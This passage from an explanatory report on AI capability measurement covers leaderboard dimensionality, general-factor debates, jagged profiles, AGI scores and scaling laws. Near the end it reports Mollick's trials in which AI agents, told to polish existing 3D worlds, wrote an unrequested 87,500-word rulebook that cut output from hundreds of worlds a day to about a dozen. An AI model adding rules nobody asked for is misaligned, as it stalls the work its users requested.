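But more dimensions do not help with every prediction. Maimon and colleagues compared their eight skills with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. For the 13 models with both kinds of result, the average of the eight skills correlated with the Arena ratings at 0.73, while a plain average of the original task scores correlated at 0.86.

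### Six scores that behave like 1.7

Instead of deciding where to stop counting, Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculate an effective dimensionality that gives large components more influence than small ones. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the components' shares of the variance, then

$$\text{effective dimensionality} = \frac{1}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \cdots}$$

The figure is not a count of abilities. It is 2 when two components each account for half of the variance, and 1.22 when their shares are 90% and 10%, because the smaller component adds little to it.

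Sha and Zhao applied the formula to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives each of 4,576 models six scores. The first component accounted for 76% of the variance, and the effective dimensionality was 1.7, meaning the six scores behaved like 1.7 independent ones. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The instruction-following scores added the most independent information. A finer breakdown, with 43 scores for each of 188 of the models, gave an effective dimensionality of 4.5.

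The number of components this method finds also depends on how they are counted. For BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the raw count was 29, but only about eight components were larger than chance would produce. Only two or three came out the same when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, and three were enough to preserve the ranking almost perfectly.

Although the leaderboard has only 1.7 effective dimensions, which model comes first depends on how the six scores are weighted. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, and the model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them. In all, 23 different models came first at least once. How often the leader lost first place depended on how the weights were drawn, from 12% of sets when they stayed close to equal to 63% when one or two benchmarks usually dominated. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the effective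 dimensionality and left about 97% of pairs of models in the same order, but the leader fell to fourth.

Most pairs of models on a long leaderboard have scores so far apart that any reasonable weighting of the benchmarks ranks them in the same order. Scores at the top are close, so a small difference in the models' relative strengths across benchmarks can change which comes first. The top models also vary more in these relative strengths than the models just below them. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and examined them in groups of 500, effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

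Two of the six benchmarks show how much the choice of models matters. Over the whole leaderboard, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, had a correlation of about 0.5. Among the 188 better-known models it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao proved that the best possible weighted sum of two tests with correlation ρ has a correlation with each of them of at most

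$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

This comes to 0.87 for the whole leaderboard, so one number can represent both tests fairly well. But it is 0.42 for the better-known models, so any single ranking of them loses information about mathematics, story reasoning or both.

Someone who picks the top-ranked model may lose very little. The 38% figure counts how often the winner changes, not how much quality is lost, and Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are lightly altered copies of a few base models, so one winner may be nearly identical to the next. The loss can be larger for a buyer with a particular use in mind. The leaderboard's overall leader came 441st on MATH, so a buyer who wanted help with mathematics could have found many higher-scoring models by sorting on that column. Still, 441st is in the top tenth, and a low overall rank would have been a good reason to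 rule a model out.

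## Do correlated scores show a single underlying ability?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a set of tests in which every test correlates positively with every other. Such correlations alone do not show that all the tests draw on one ability. Separate abilities can produce the same correlations if the tests draw on overlapping sets of them, or if something outside the models, such as developers' growing budgets, raises all the abilities together.

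### Spearman's case for a common cause

The psychologist Charles Spearman founded this line of research with *General Intelligence* (1904), in which he ranked boys at an English preparatory school in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and how finely they could distinguish pitch. All 15 pairs of rankings correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French.

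His argument relied on the pattern of the correlations as well as their sign. Suppose each score is a mixture of one general ability and a part peculiar to that test. If a is a test's correlation with the general ability, then the correlation between tests i and j is

$$r_{ij} = a_i \, a_j$$

If four tests have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the correlation between any two is the product of their values, the 0.9 test correlates with the last two at 0.63 and 0.54, and the 0.8 test correlates with them at 0.56 and 0.48. The first test's correlation is 1.125 times the second's in both cases, and the ratio would be the same for any further test. Spearman's marks came close to this pattern. Classics had a higher correlation than French with each of the other four rankings, by a ratio of between 1.02 and 1.16. He thought this regularity was far too great for chance and attributed the correlations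 to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which allowed for more than one.

### Thomson's dice

The same correlations can arise without any general ability. For example, three tests might draw on three unrelated abilities, which all vary by the same amount across test-takers.

| Test | Reading | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
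| 3 | yes | no | yes |

If three tests draw equally on two independent abilities each, the first on A and B, the second on B and C, and the third on A and C, then every pair of tests shares one ability. Each pair's scores therefore correlate at 0.5, although no ability contributes to all three tests. A single general ability that accounted for half of the variation in each test would produce the same correlations, so an analyst who saw only the correlations could not tell which arrangement had produced them.

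Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, made the point on a larger scale with dice. Each die stood for a small ability, and the score on a test was the sum of the dice assigned to it. Some dice counted towards several tests. The expected correlation between two tests is

$$r = \frac{\text{dice in common}}{\sqrt{\text{dice in first test} \times \text{dice in second test}}}$$

Thomson spread 145 dice over ten tests. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 towards between two and five, so no die affected more than half of the tests. Two of the tests, for example, had 20 and 21 dice, with 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 0.244. All 45 expected correlations were still positive. They differed by only 0.016 on average from the correlations in another arrangement, in which 19 dice counted towards every test. Thomson calculated that a researcher would need results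 from more than a thousand people to tell the two arrangements apart. He and his students then threw the full set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and the scores passed Spearman's statistical check for a general factor.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand. Thomson replied that a check for a general factor should not give a positive result for any arrangement that lacks one. The book chapter *A Sampling Theory of Ability* (online edition 2016) argues that random overlaps also produce the same pattern. According to *A Gaggle of g's*, a critical history of the dispute, each test in Thomson's mature theory samples from a pool of small elements that he called bonds. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* and also discussed a model that van der Maas and colleagues proposed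 in 2006. In that model, abilities that start out separate become correlated because each helps the others to develop.

Thomson's result neither proves nor disproves that general ability exists. He called its existence "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

Almost every language model benchmark requires a model to read a question, follow instructions and give its answer in the right form, so some overlap between tests is hard to avoid. The amount of overlap varies, as do the correlations between scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling details from lists, but only 0.11 between a task about sports and a puzzle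 about who is lying. Thomson's theory predicts such differences, but so does a theory that combines a general ability with smaller special abilities.

### The deep world and the contingent world

In Thomson's theory, test scores correlate because the tests draw on some of the same components. In Epoch AI's "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately, and scores can correlate even if the tests share no components. In its "deep" world, a single ability raises every score.

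Epoch AI finds precedents for both worlds in the history of AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models were more like what one would expect in the deep world. They were trained only to predict the next piece of text, mostly on lightly filtered web pages, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

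The evidence from current models is mixed. "Claudiness" suggests that Anthropic's work on office and computer tasks did not make Claude equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. But that spending is also compatible with the deep world if practice in one industry improves performance in others.

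The difference has large financial consequences. In the contingent world, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Models could keep improving in every area, but only while investors funded work on each ability.

### How a shared trend imitates a general ability

Suppose every test score consists of a trend that rises with a model's release date and a part unrelated to anything else. Across a set of models, the trend has a variance of 3 and the unrelated part a variance of 1, so each score has a variance of 4. Two scores have only the trend in common, which gives them a covariance of 3 and a correlation of

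$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{4 \times 4}} = 0.75$$

With twelve such tests, the first principal component would account for 77% of the variance, even if developers had improved each of the twelve abilities separately. If an analyst subtracted the part of each score that the release date predicts, only the unrelated parts would remain, and the correlation between tests would fall to zero.

The table shows why this subtraction cannot by itself distinguish between the two worlds. The numbers in brackets are variances.

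| World | What every score contains | Correlation | Correlation after removing release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Date trend in separate abilities (3), unrelated part (1) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Deep | One ability that depends only on date (3), unrelated part (1) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Contingent | Date trend (3), developer's overall spending (1), unrelated part (1) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Deep | One ability that rises with date (3) and also differs between models of the same date (1), unrelated part (1) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

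Subtracting the trend over time from the scores shows how much of their correlation a shared trend could explain, but not whether a single ability produced it. A single ability may still be responsible if the correlation vanishes, because the subtraction removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time. Any correlation that remains may exist because some developers spend more on everything.

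Spearman had the same problem with children's ages, since older pupils tend to do better in every subject. So in one of his measures, he ranked boys by the gap between their examination rank and their age rank. A boy who came 20th in the examinations and was 22nd in age ranked above one who came 15th and was 16th in age.

### Removing release date and model size

Real benchmark scores keep much of their correlation after such corrections. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Of the 548 configurations listed, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance,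 close to the 77% in the invented example, where no general ability existed.

Parallel analysis found only one factor larger than chance would produce. Zhu still extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a factor extracted alone would account for all of the benchmarks' shared variance by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Release date could account for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor (R-squared = 0.505).

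After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall was −5.3 to 32.7, which includes zero, so the fall could be due to chance. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each of the 89 models, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and fell by 24.1 points. The size of the date effect is therefore uncertain. But parallel analysis still found one factor after the correction, and a shared straight-line trend cannot explain that factor. Even among models released at about the same time, something makes some models better than others at many tests at once.

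Zhu also checked whether several factors predict scores better than one number does. Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the other benchmarks achieved an R-squared of 0.771, and three factors achieved 0.808. This small advantage appeared with both linear methods Zhu tried but reversed with both tree-based methods, which make predictions by repeatedly splitting the models into groups and were less accurate overall.

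Even the linear result is weak evidence for several abilities. A plain average gives all eleven benchmarks equal weight, although some may measure a shared ability more accurately than others. A regression on three factors can partly correct for that, so it could beat the average even if all the scores reflected a single ability. The predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, so part of the regression's success may come from similarities among the four economic benchmarks. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

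Model size is another possible shared cause. Developers of leading models seldom publish it, but it is known for the open models that Kearns studied. Kearns used each model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network, to predict its score on each task, then subtracted that prediction from the actual score. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

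Kearns goes too far in concluding that the general factor in such data is best explained as a stand-in for size. Three-quarters of the average correlation remained after the effect of size was subtracted, and size accounted for only 47% of the differences between AI models on the largest factor. That factor's share of the common variance fell from 72% in the original scores to 41% in Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size. But the share was also 41% without size when the scores were put on the new scale that model uses, so the drop came from the change of scale, which turns S-shaped relationships into straight lines.

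Model size is as ambiguous as release date. A larger network might have more of a single ability, or it might retain more of everything in its training, including unrelated skills.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers now specialise more than they used to, the general factor should account for less of the difference between recent models than between older ones. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this has happened. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models and calculated the first principal component separately for models from different periods, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

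| Release period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, developers first used the same method, training larger models on more data, but their methods diverged as they added long chains of reasoning, tools and specialised training for code.

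The 64% is weak evidence because it rests on four models, too few for a statistical test. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period to destroy any relationship between benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The decline between the two earlier periods has more support, but it compares eight models with seven, and ceiling effects may have contributed to it. As top models approach full marks, small errors make up more of the remaining differences between them, so correlations can fall even if the underlying abilities have not diverged.

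Krakauer reached the same conclusion as Zhu about release date, using a larger sample. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, removing the date trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of trade-offs, such as models gaining in knowledge at the expense of code. But the subtraction alone produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it removes roughly each model's average. A model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. If the five sets of leftover scores add up to zero for each model and vary equally, their average correlation is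 exactly −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists.

Scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and scores in school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Each pair may share a narrower ability, although 19 models are few for such a fine distinction.

### Evidence that could separate the two worlds

Epoch AI proposes testing models on a benchmark for something unusual that none of them was trained to do. A model's general score should predict its result well in the "deep" world, where a single underlying ability explains the correlated scores, and poorly in the "contingent" world, where it doesn't. Using models released within a few months of each other would keep improvement over time from affecting the comparison.

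Such a benchmark is hard to find. Outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that tests on which leading models do badly attract more attention than others, which would make the well-known examples a biased sample. Thomson's overlap is also a problem, because even a very strange test requires models to read and follow instructions, and would therefore correlate somewhat with other benchmarks in the contingent world too. So the general score would have to predict results better than reading and instruction-following scores do.

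An experiment could avoid several of these problems. Kearns points out that observed scores cannot establish causes, and suggests intervening on the parts of a network linked to a particular ability. Developers could also take two copies of one model, train one of them further on tax accounting, and test both on organic chemistry. The copies would have the same size, developer and earlier training, so none of these could explain a difference in their chemistry scores. In the deep world, the extra training would improve both accounting and chemistry, while in the contingent world it would improve only accounting. Repeating the experiment with many pairs of fields would show how far improvement spreads, which may be widely from some fields and hardly at all from others.

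## How can abilities be uneven and still fit one scale?

AI models can rank in the same order on every test and still have profiles quite unlike any person's. The positive manifold, in which models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, is found by comparing models with each other. A model's profile is jagged if, compared with people, it is far above human level on some abilities and below it on others.

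O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the word "jagged" to a 2023 paper co-written by the business professor Ethan Mollick, which described a "jagged technological frontier": AI could do some tasks easily but not others that seemed no harder. The phrase probably inspired the researcher Andrej Karpathy to write of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was using "jagged" for systems that did many well-defined tasks very well, although simple errors could still derail them in longer projects.

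Critics of the single scale point out that people can take basic abilities for granted in each other but not in AI systems. An employer who hires a chemist doesn't check whether she can remember last week's meeting, because nearly every adult can. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this difference to abilities that AI systems lack, such as monitoring one's own thinking and changing approach after repeated failure, and concludes that human intuitions about how AI performance carries over between tasks are "dramatically off the mark". The critics say that if a system can be expert at chemistry and still have a failing that no human chemist has, no common amount of capability underlies its scores.

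That conclusion doesn't follow, as a small example shows.

### Comparing models with a person

Suppose every model has a level, and it scores twice that level on science and exactly that level on puzzles. Neither test has a maximum score. A person scores 30 on science and 80 on puzzles.

| Test-taker | Science | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model at level 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Model at level 20 | 40 | 20 |
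| Model at level 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Model at level 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Person | 30 | 80 |

The correlation between the models' two scores is 1, and a model's level determines both scores exactly. But models overtake the person on science at level 15 and on puzzles only at level 80. Every model between those levels is therefore jagged, better than the person at science but worse at puzzles.

The person doesn't fit on the models' scale because their science score puts them at level 15 and their puzzle score puts them at level 80. Adding the person to the four models cuts the correlation between the two scores from 1 to 0.64. An index that added the two scores would give the person the same total as a model that scores about 73 on science and 37 on puzzles, which describes the person poorly. Changing the units of either test would not help, since the person's score would change along with the models'.

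So jaggedness is strong evidence against placing people on the same scale as models, but it is no evidence against a single scale for models alone. It is also strong evidence that a model with human-level ability in science need not be near human level at puzzles.

Real models show something like this pattern. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including working memory and understanding other people's thoughts. The systems' results varied more between capabilities than between model families. To compare capabilities, the researchers had a language model grade test questions from 0 to 5 by how much of each capability they demand. Most adults should manage a level 1 demand, and only a small minority a level 5 one. These levels rest partly on the researchers' intuitions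 about how common each ability is.

For a firmer comparison, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests of ten mental faculties. A system's profile would show the percentage of people it outperformed on each one. This would put science and puzzles in the same units, but it couldn't show how far ahead a system is once it outperforms everyone tested.

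### Four axes for models and people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem when it added human groups to the one-dimensional scale behind the ECI. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ordering by difficulty fits both groups. The lab had to exclude eight benchmarks that people find easy from its one-axis version, and in September 2026 it published a version with four axes.

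Each test-taker, whether a model or a human group, has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, four positive loadings a₁ to a₄ that set how much each ability counts, and a guessing floor g, which is 0.25 for a four-option exam. The expected score is

$$g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+a_3\theta_3+a_4\theta_4-d)}}$$

A strong ability can make up for a weak one. If a benchmark weights two abilities equally, with a loading of 1 each, a model with 3 on one and 0 on the other has the same expected score as a model with 1.5 on both. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one best estimate.

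Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks contains a score, and the average test-taker has about six. Many combinations of abilities and loadings explain so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the program first settled on two different sets of axes. The lab therefore added two prior assumptions, meaning beliefs that the program starts from before it sees the scores:

- Domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The scores cannot overrule this.
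- A new model is probably better than its predecessor in the same family, and more so after a longer gap. The scores can overrule this.

When the lab assumed only the ordering of human groups, the runs still split between two sets of axes, but with both assumptions they all produced the same set. The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Projection |
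|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average people, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
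| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but not properly tested | None |

AI has a large lead over humans on science tests. The best model scored 81% on a set of chemistry questions, while experts scored 43%. But the lab warns that such tests mostly reward recall across a whole field, which no human specialist needs. The human lead on Legacy QA means little, because no leading model has taken the tests that best define that axis.

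The dates assume that the record on each axis keeps rising at its recent rate. They also depend on where the human groups are placed, which varied across the lab's ten runs. Six runs produced the projections above. The other four produced the same axes and fitted the scores equally well, but placed the human groups much lower on Agentic Capabilities and somewhat higher on Fluid Intelligence. Under that placement, models will soon pass every human group at agentic work but are still below the average person at abstract puzzles. The crossing dates shift by a few months to a few years. The leading models' positions hardly change, so we know where these models stand relative to each other much better than where they stand relative to people.

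Four axes also predicted held-out scores far better than one. The lab used a logarithmic measure that is higher when a model gives more probability to the scores that occurred, and the four-axis version came out about 1,000 points ahead, with a standard error of 33. Most of the advantage came from the extra axes, since dropping both prior assumptions lowered the result by only about 107 points. Three axes did worse than four by 191 points.

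This result doesn't show that AI models alone need four dimensions, because the comparison also included human groups and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis cannot fit. In the science-and-puzzles example, a second axis would improve predictions once the person was added to the table, even though the models need only one. Repeating the comparison with models alone would show how much of the advantage remains.

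### A score for closeness to a human profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its mental abilities. It scores models on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from decades of factor analysis. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

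| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it scores at least as high under any choice of weights. Yet both models are very uneven by human standards. Neither could store new information from one session to the next, which most adults do without effort when they remember yesterday's grocery list. Both also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts, which counts towards memory retrieval.

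Points for each ability stop at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 gets the maximum 10 points for mathematics and would get no more if it could prove new theorems. This cap prevents superhuman mathematics from making up for poor memory, although strengths up to that level still can. The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. If memory storage and retrieval were merged into one ability, leaving nine with equal weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

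Hendrycks and colleagues haven't published an official update for newer models. In August 2026, their website for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is the score of a model from 2025, not of the current leaders.

### Averages and bottlenecks

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, but they calculate their overall score by adding up scores for separate abilities. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and that it would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total.

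*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps a single number but penalises unevenness. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \cdots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the x's are the ability scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The ordinary average has p = 1. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. Large negative values of p bring the result close to the lowest score. Two systems with the same ordinary average can score very differently when p is below 1.

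| Summary | Abilities of 50 and 50 | Abilities of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 |
| Minimum | 50 | 10 |

The paper gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, but the geometric mean is almost zero because GPT-5 scores very low on abilities such as memory storage. Combining the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24%. The paper defends this figure as closer to GPT-5's results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18%, but one benchmark is weak evidence. The 24% also depends as much on the choice of p as the ordinary average does, which uses p = 1.

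A minimum has a different fault. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of zero, so this measure shows no progress between them. It also depends heavily on which abilities are on the list. If memory storage were left off, GPT-5's minimum would be 30% of the adult standard, its score for speed, while GPT-4's would still be zero.

Whether an average or a minimum is more informative depends on how a job combines abilities. Mollick's December 2025 essay *The Shape of AI* gives an example from reviews of medical research. An AI system found the relevant studies and extracted their results more accurately than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors in the review but were enough to prevent full automation. With an expert to fill the gaps, 12 work-years of reviewing took two days.

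In that case, the system's average score across abilities is a fairly good measure of the time saved, while its lowest score shows whether the job still needs the expert. The missing abilities were also partly due to missing equipment. Giving the system an email account might remove one bottleneck without changing the model. The job would then be much closer to full automation, even though the system's average score would barely change.

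Employers face the same choice when they match systems to jobs. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees how important each capability was to their work and used the answers to weight the AI systems' profiles. This suitability score is a weighted average and doesn't show whether a system reaches the minimum a task requires. Prunty and colleagues recommend using it to choose what to pilot, not to replace a pilot.

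To find out which rule benchmarks follow, the lab behind the four-axis study tested one version in which abilities can make up for each other and another in which success requires all of them at once. The second version never converged on a solution, and a compromise between the two predicted scores less well than the first. This is only weak evidence against bottlenecks, because 94% of the table was empty. Most benchmarks also consist of short, separate tasks, where a missing ability lowers the score but doesn't stop the rest of the work.

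### Whether the gaps are closing

A model's weaknesses can disappear without its profile becoming more even. In the science-and-puzzles example, a model at level 20 is 10 points ahead of the person on science and 60 behind on puzzles. At level 80, it has caught up on puzzles but is 130 points ahead on science. The gap between its best and worst results, relative to the person, has grown from 70 points to 130.

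GPT-5 scored 7 points higher than GPT-4 on reasoning and 6 points higher on mathematics, but no higher on memory storage. The gap between the best and worst abilities grew from 8 points in GPT-4 to the full 10 in GPT-5.

Progress on puzzles was fast after that. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a score of 85% for GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026, well above the average human test-taker's 60%. But models fell far behind humans again on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the test-taker in unfamiliar games. ARC Prize describes it as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100%.

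Those figures are from spring 2026, and both models now have successors. Puzzle designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) looked for gaps in Claude Fable 5.2's abilities by giving it long and varied projects. His standard for AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. By that standard, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. It turned a small keyboard with no public instructions into a games console on the first attempt. It also produced a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it.

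Mollick found that the remaining gaps were in taste and judgment, and no longer in simple errors or invented facts. He asked Fable to make an enjoyable version of a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Fable identified none of them on its own.

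The same fault appeared on a larger scale when Fable directed teams of AI agents building 3D worlds. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that after Mollick told the agents to stop adding worlds and polish the existing 328, they wrote a rulebook nobody had asked for. They added a rule for each new problem and never deleted any. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and output had fallen from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. A research paper also grew to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis.

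These cases fit the suggestion in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that poor self-monitoring underlies many failures that look separate. But they are one person's trials, and no human team attempted the same projects for comparison. Mollick notes that many human organisations build bureaucracies too, and that his own vague instruction to polish prompted this one. He doesn't expect the present phase to be permanent, and Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes him wondering "a bit anxiously, how long it will last".

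It's also unclear whether Fable lacks an ability or doesn't use one that it has. It made the literature course livelier as soon as Mollick complained, so it had at least some of the required skill. A tester could give the model its own finished drafts, ask whether each is too long or too dull, and compare its answers with those of experienced editors. If the answers agreed, the model would have the ability but tend not to use it unprompted, and a capability profile should not count that ability as missing.

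## Does pretraining loss predict what a model can do?

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error at predicting the next piece of text in pretraining, the first stage of training, and developers can measure it without running any benchmarks. If loss determined what a model can do, this one number would summarise the model's abilities, and developers could forecast them from their budgets. Loss comes close to determining abilities when models learn from the same data and go through the same later training, but it is a much poorer guide when either differs.

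### From compute to loss

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text.

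A scaling law relates this average to the size of the model and the amount of data. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used form:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain no matter how large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "She was born in" can continue with hundreds of places. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has a size term half as large. Its data term stays the same, so developers usually increase both parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

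In principle, a developer can fit this law to small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it, but the prediction can easily go wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Small errors still compounded as they extrapolated. They therefore recommend small models for learning how a design behaves as it grows, and are more cautious about using them for exact predictions.

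### From loss to accuracy

To forecast a test score, researchers add a second step. They predict loss from compute, then convert loss into accuracy, typically with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = d + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-b(L_0 - L)}}$$

Here d is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can add to it, L₀ is the loss halfway up the curve, and b sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose an exam has four options per question, so d is 0.25 and a is 0.75, and that L₀ is 2.1 and b is 20. The irreducible loss in this example is 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above that.

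| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.700 | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 2.400 | 25% |
| 10²² | 2.190 | 36% |
| 10²³ | 2.043 | 82% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.940 | 97% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.868 | 99% |

Loss falls smoothly with each tenfold increase in compute, but by less each time. The first increase brings the largest fall in loss and no visible gain in accuracy, while the third raises accuracy from 36% to 82%. The two smallest models both score 25%, so a forecaster who had tested only those two could not have predicted where accuracy would start to rise, even with a perfect forecast of loss.

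Strict scoring is one reason such curves can be steep. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. A model with a loss of 0.5 per token on that answer gives the whole answer a probability of 0.7%. At a loss of 0.1 per token, the probability is 37%.

### The case for loss as an index

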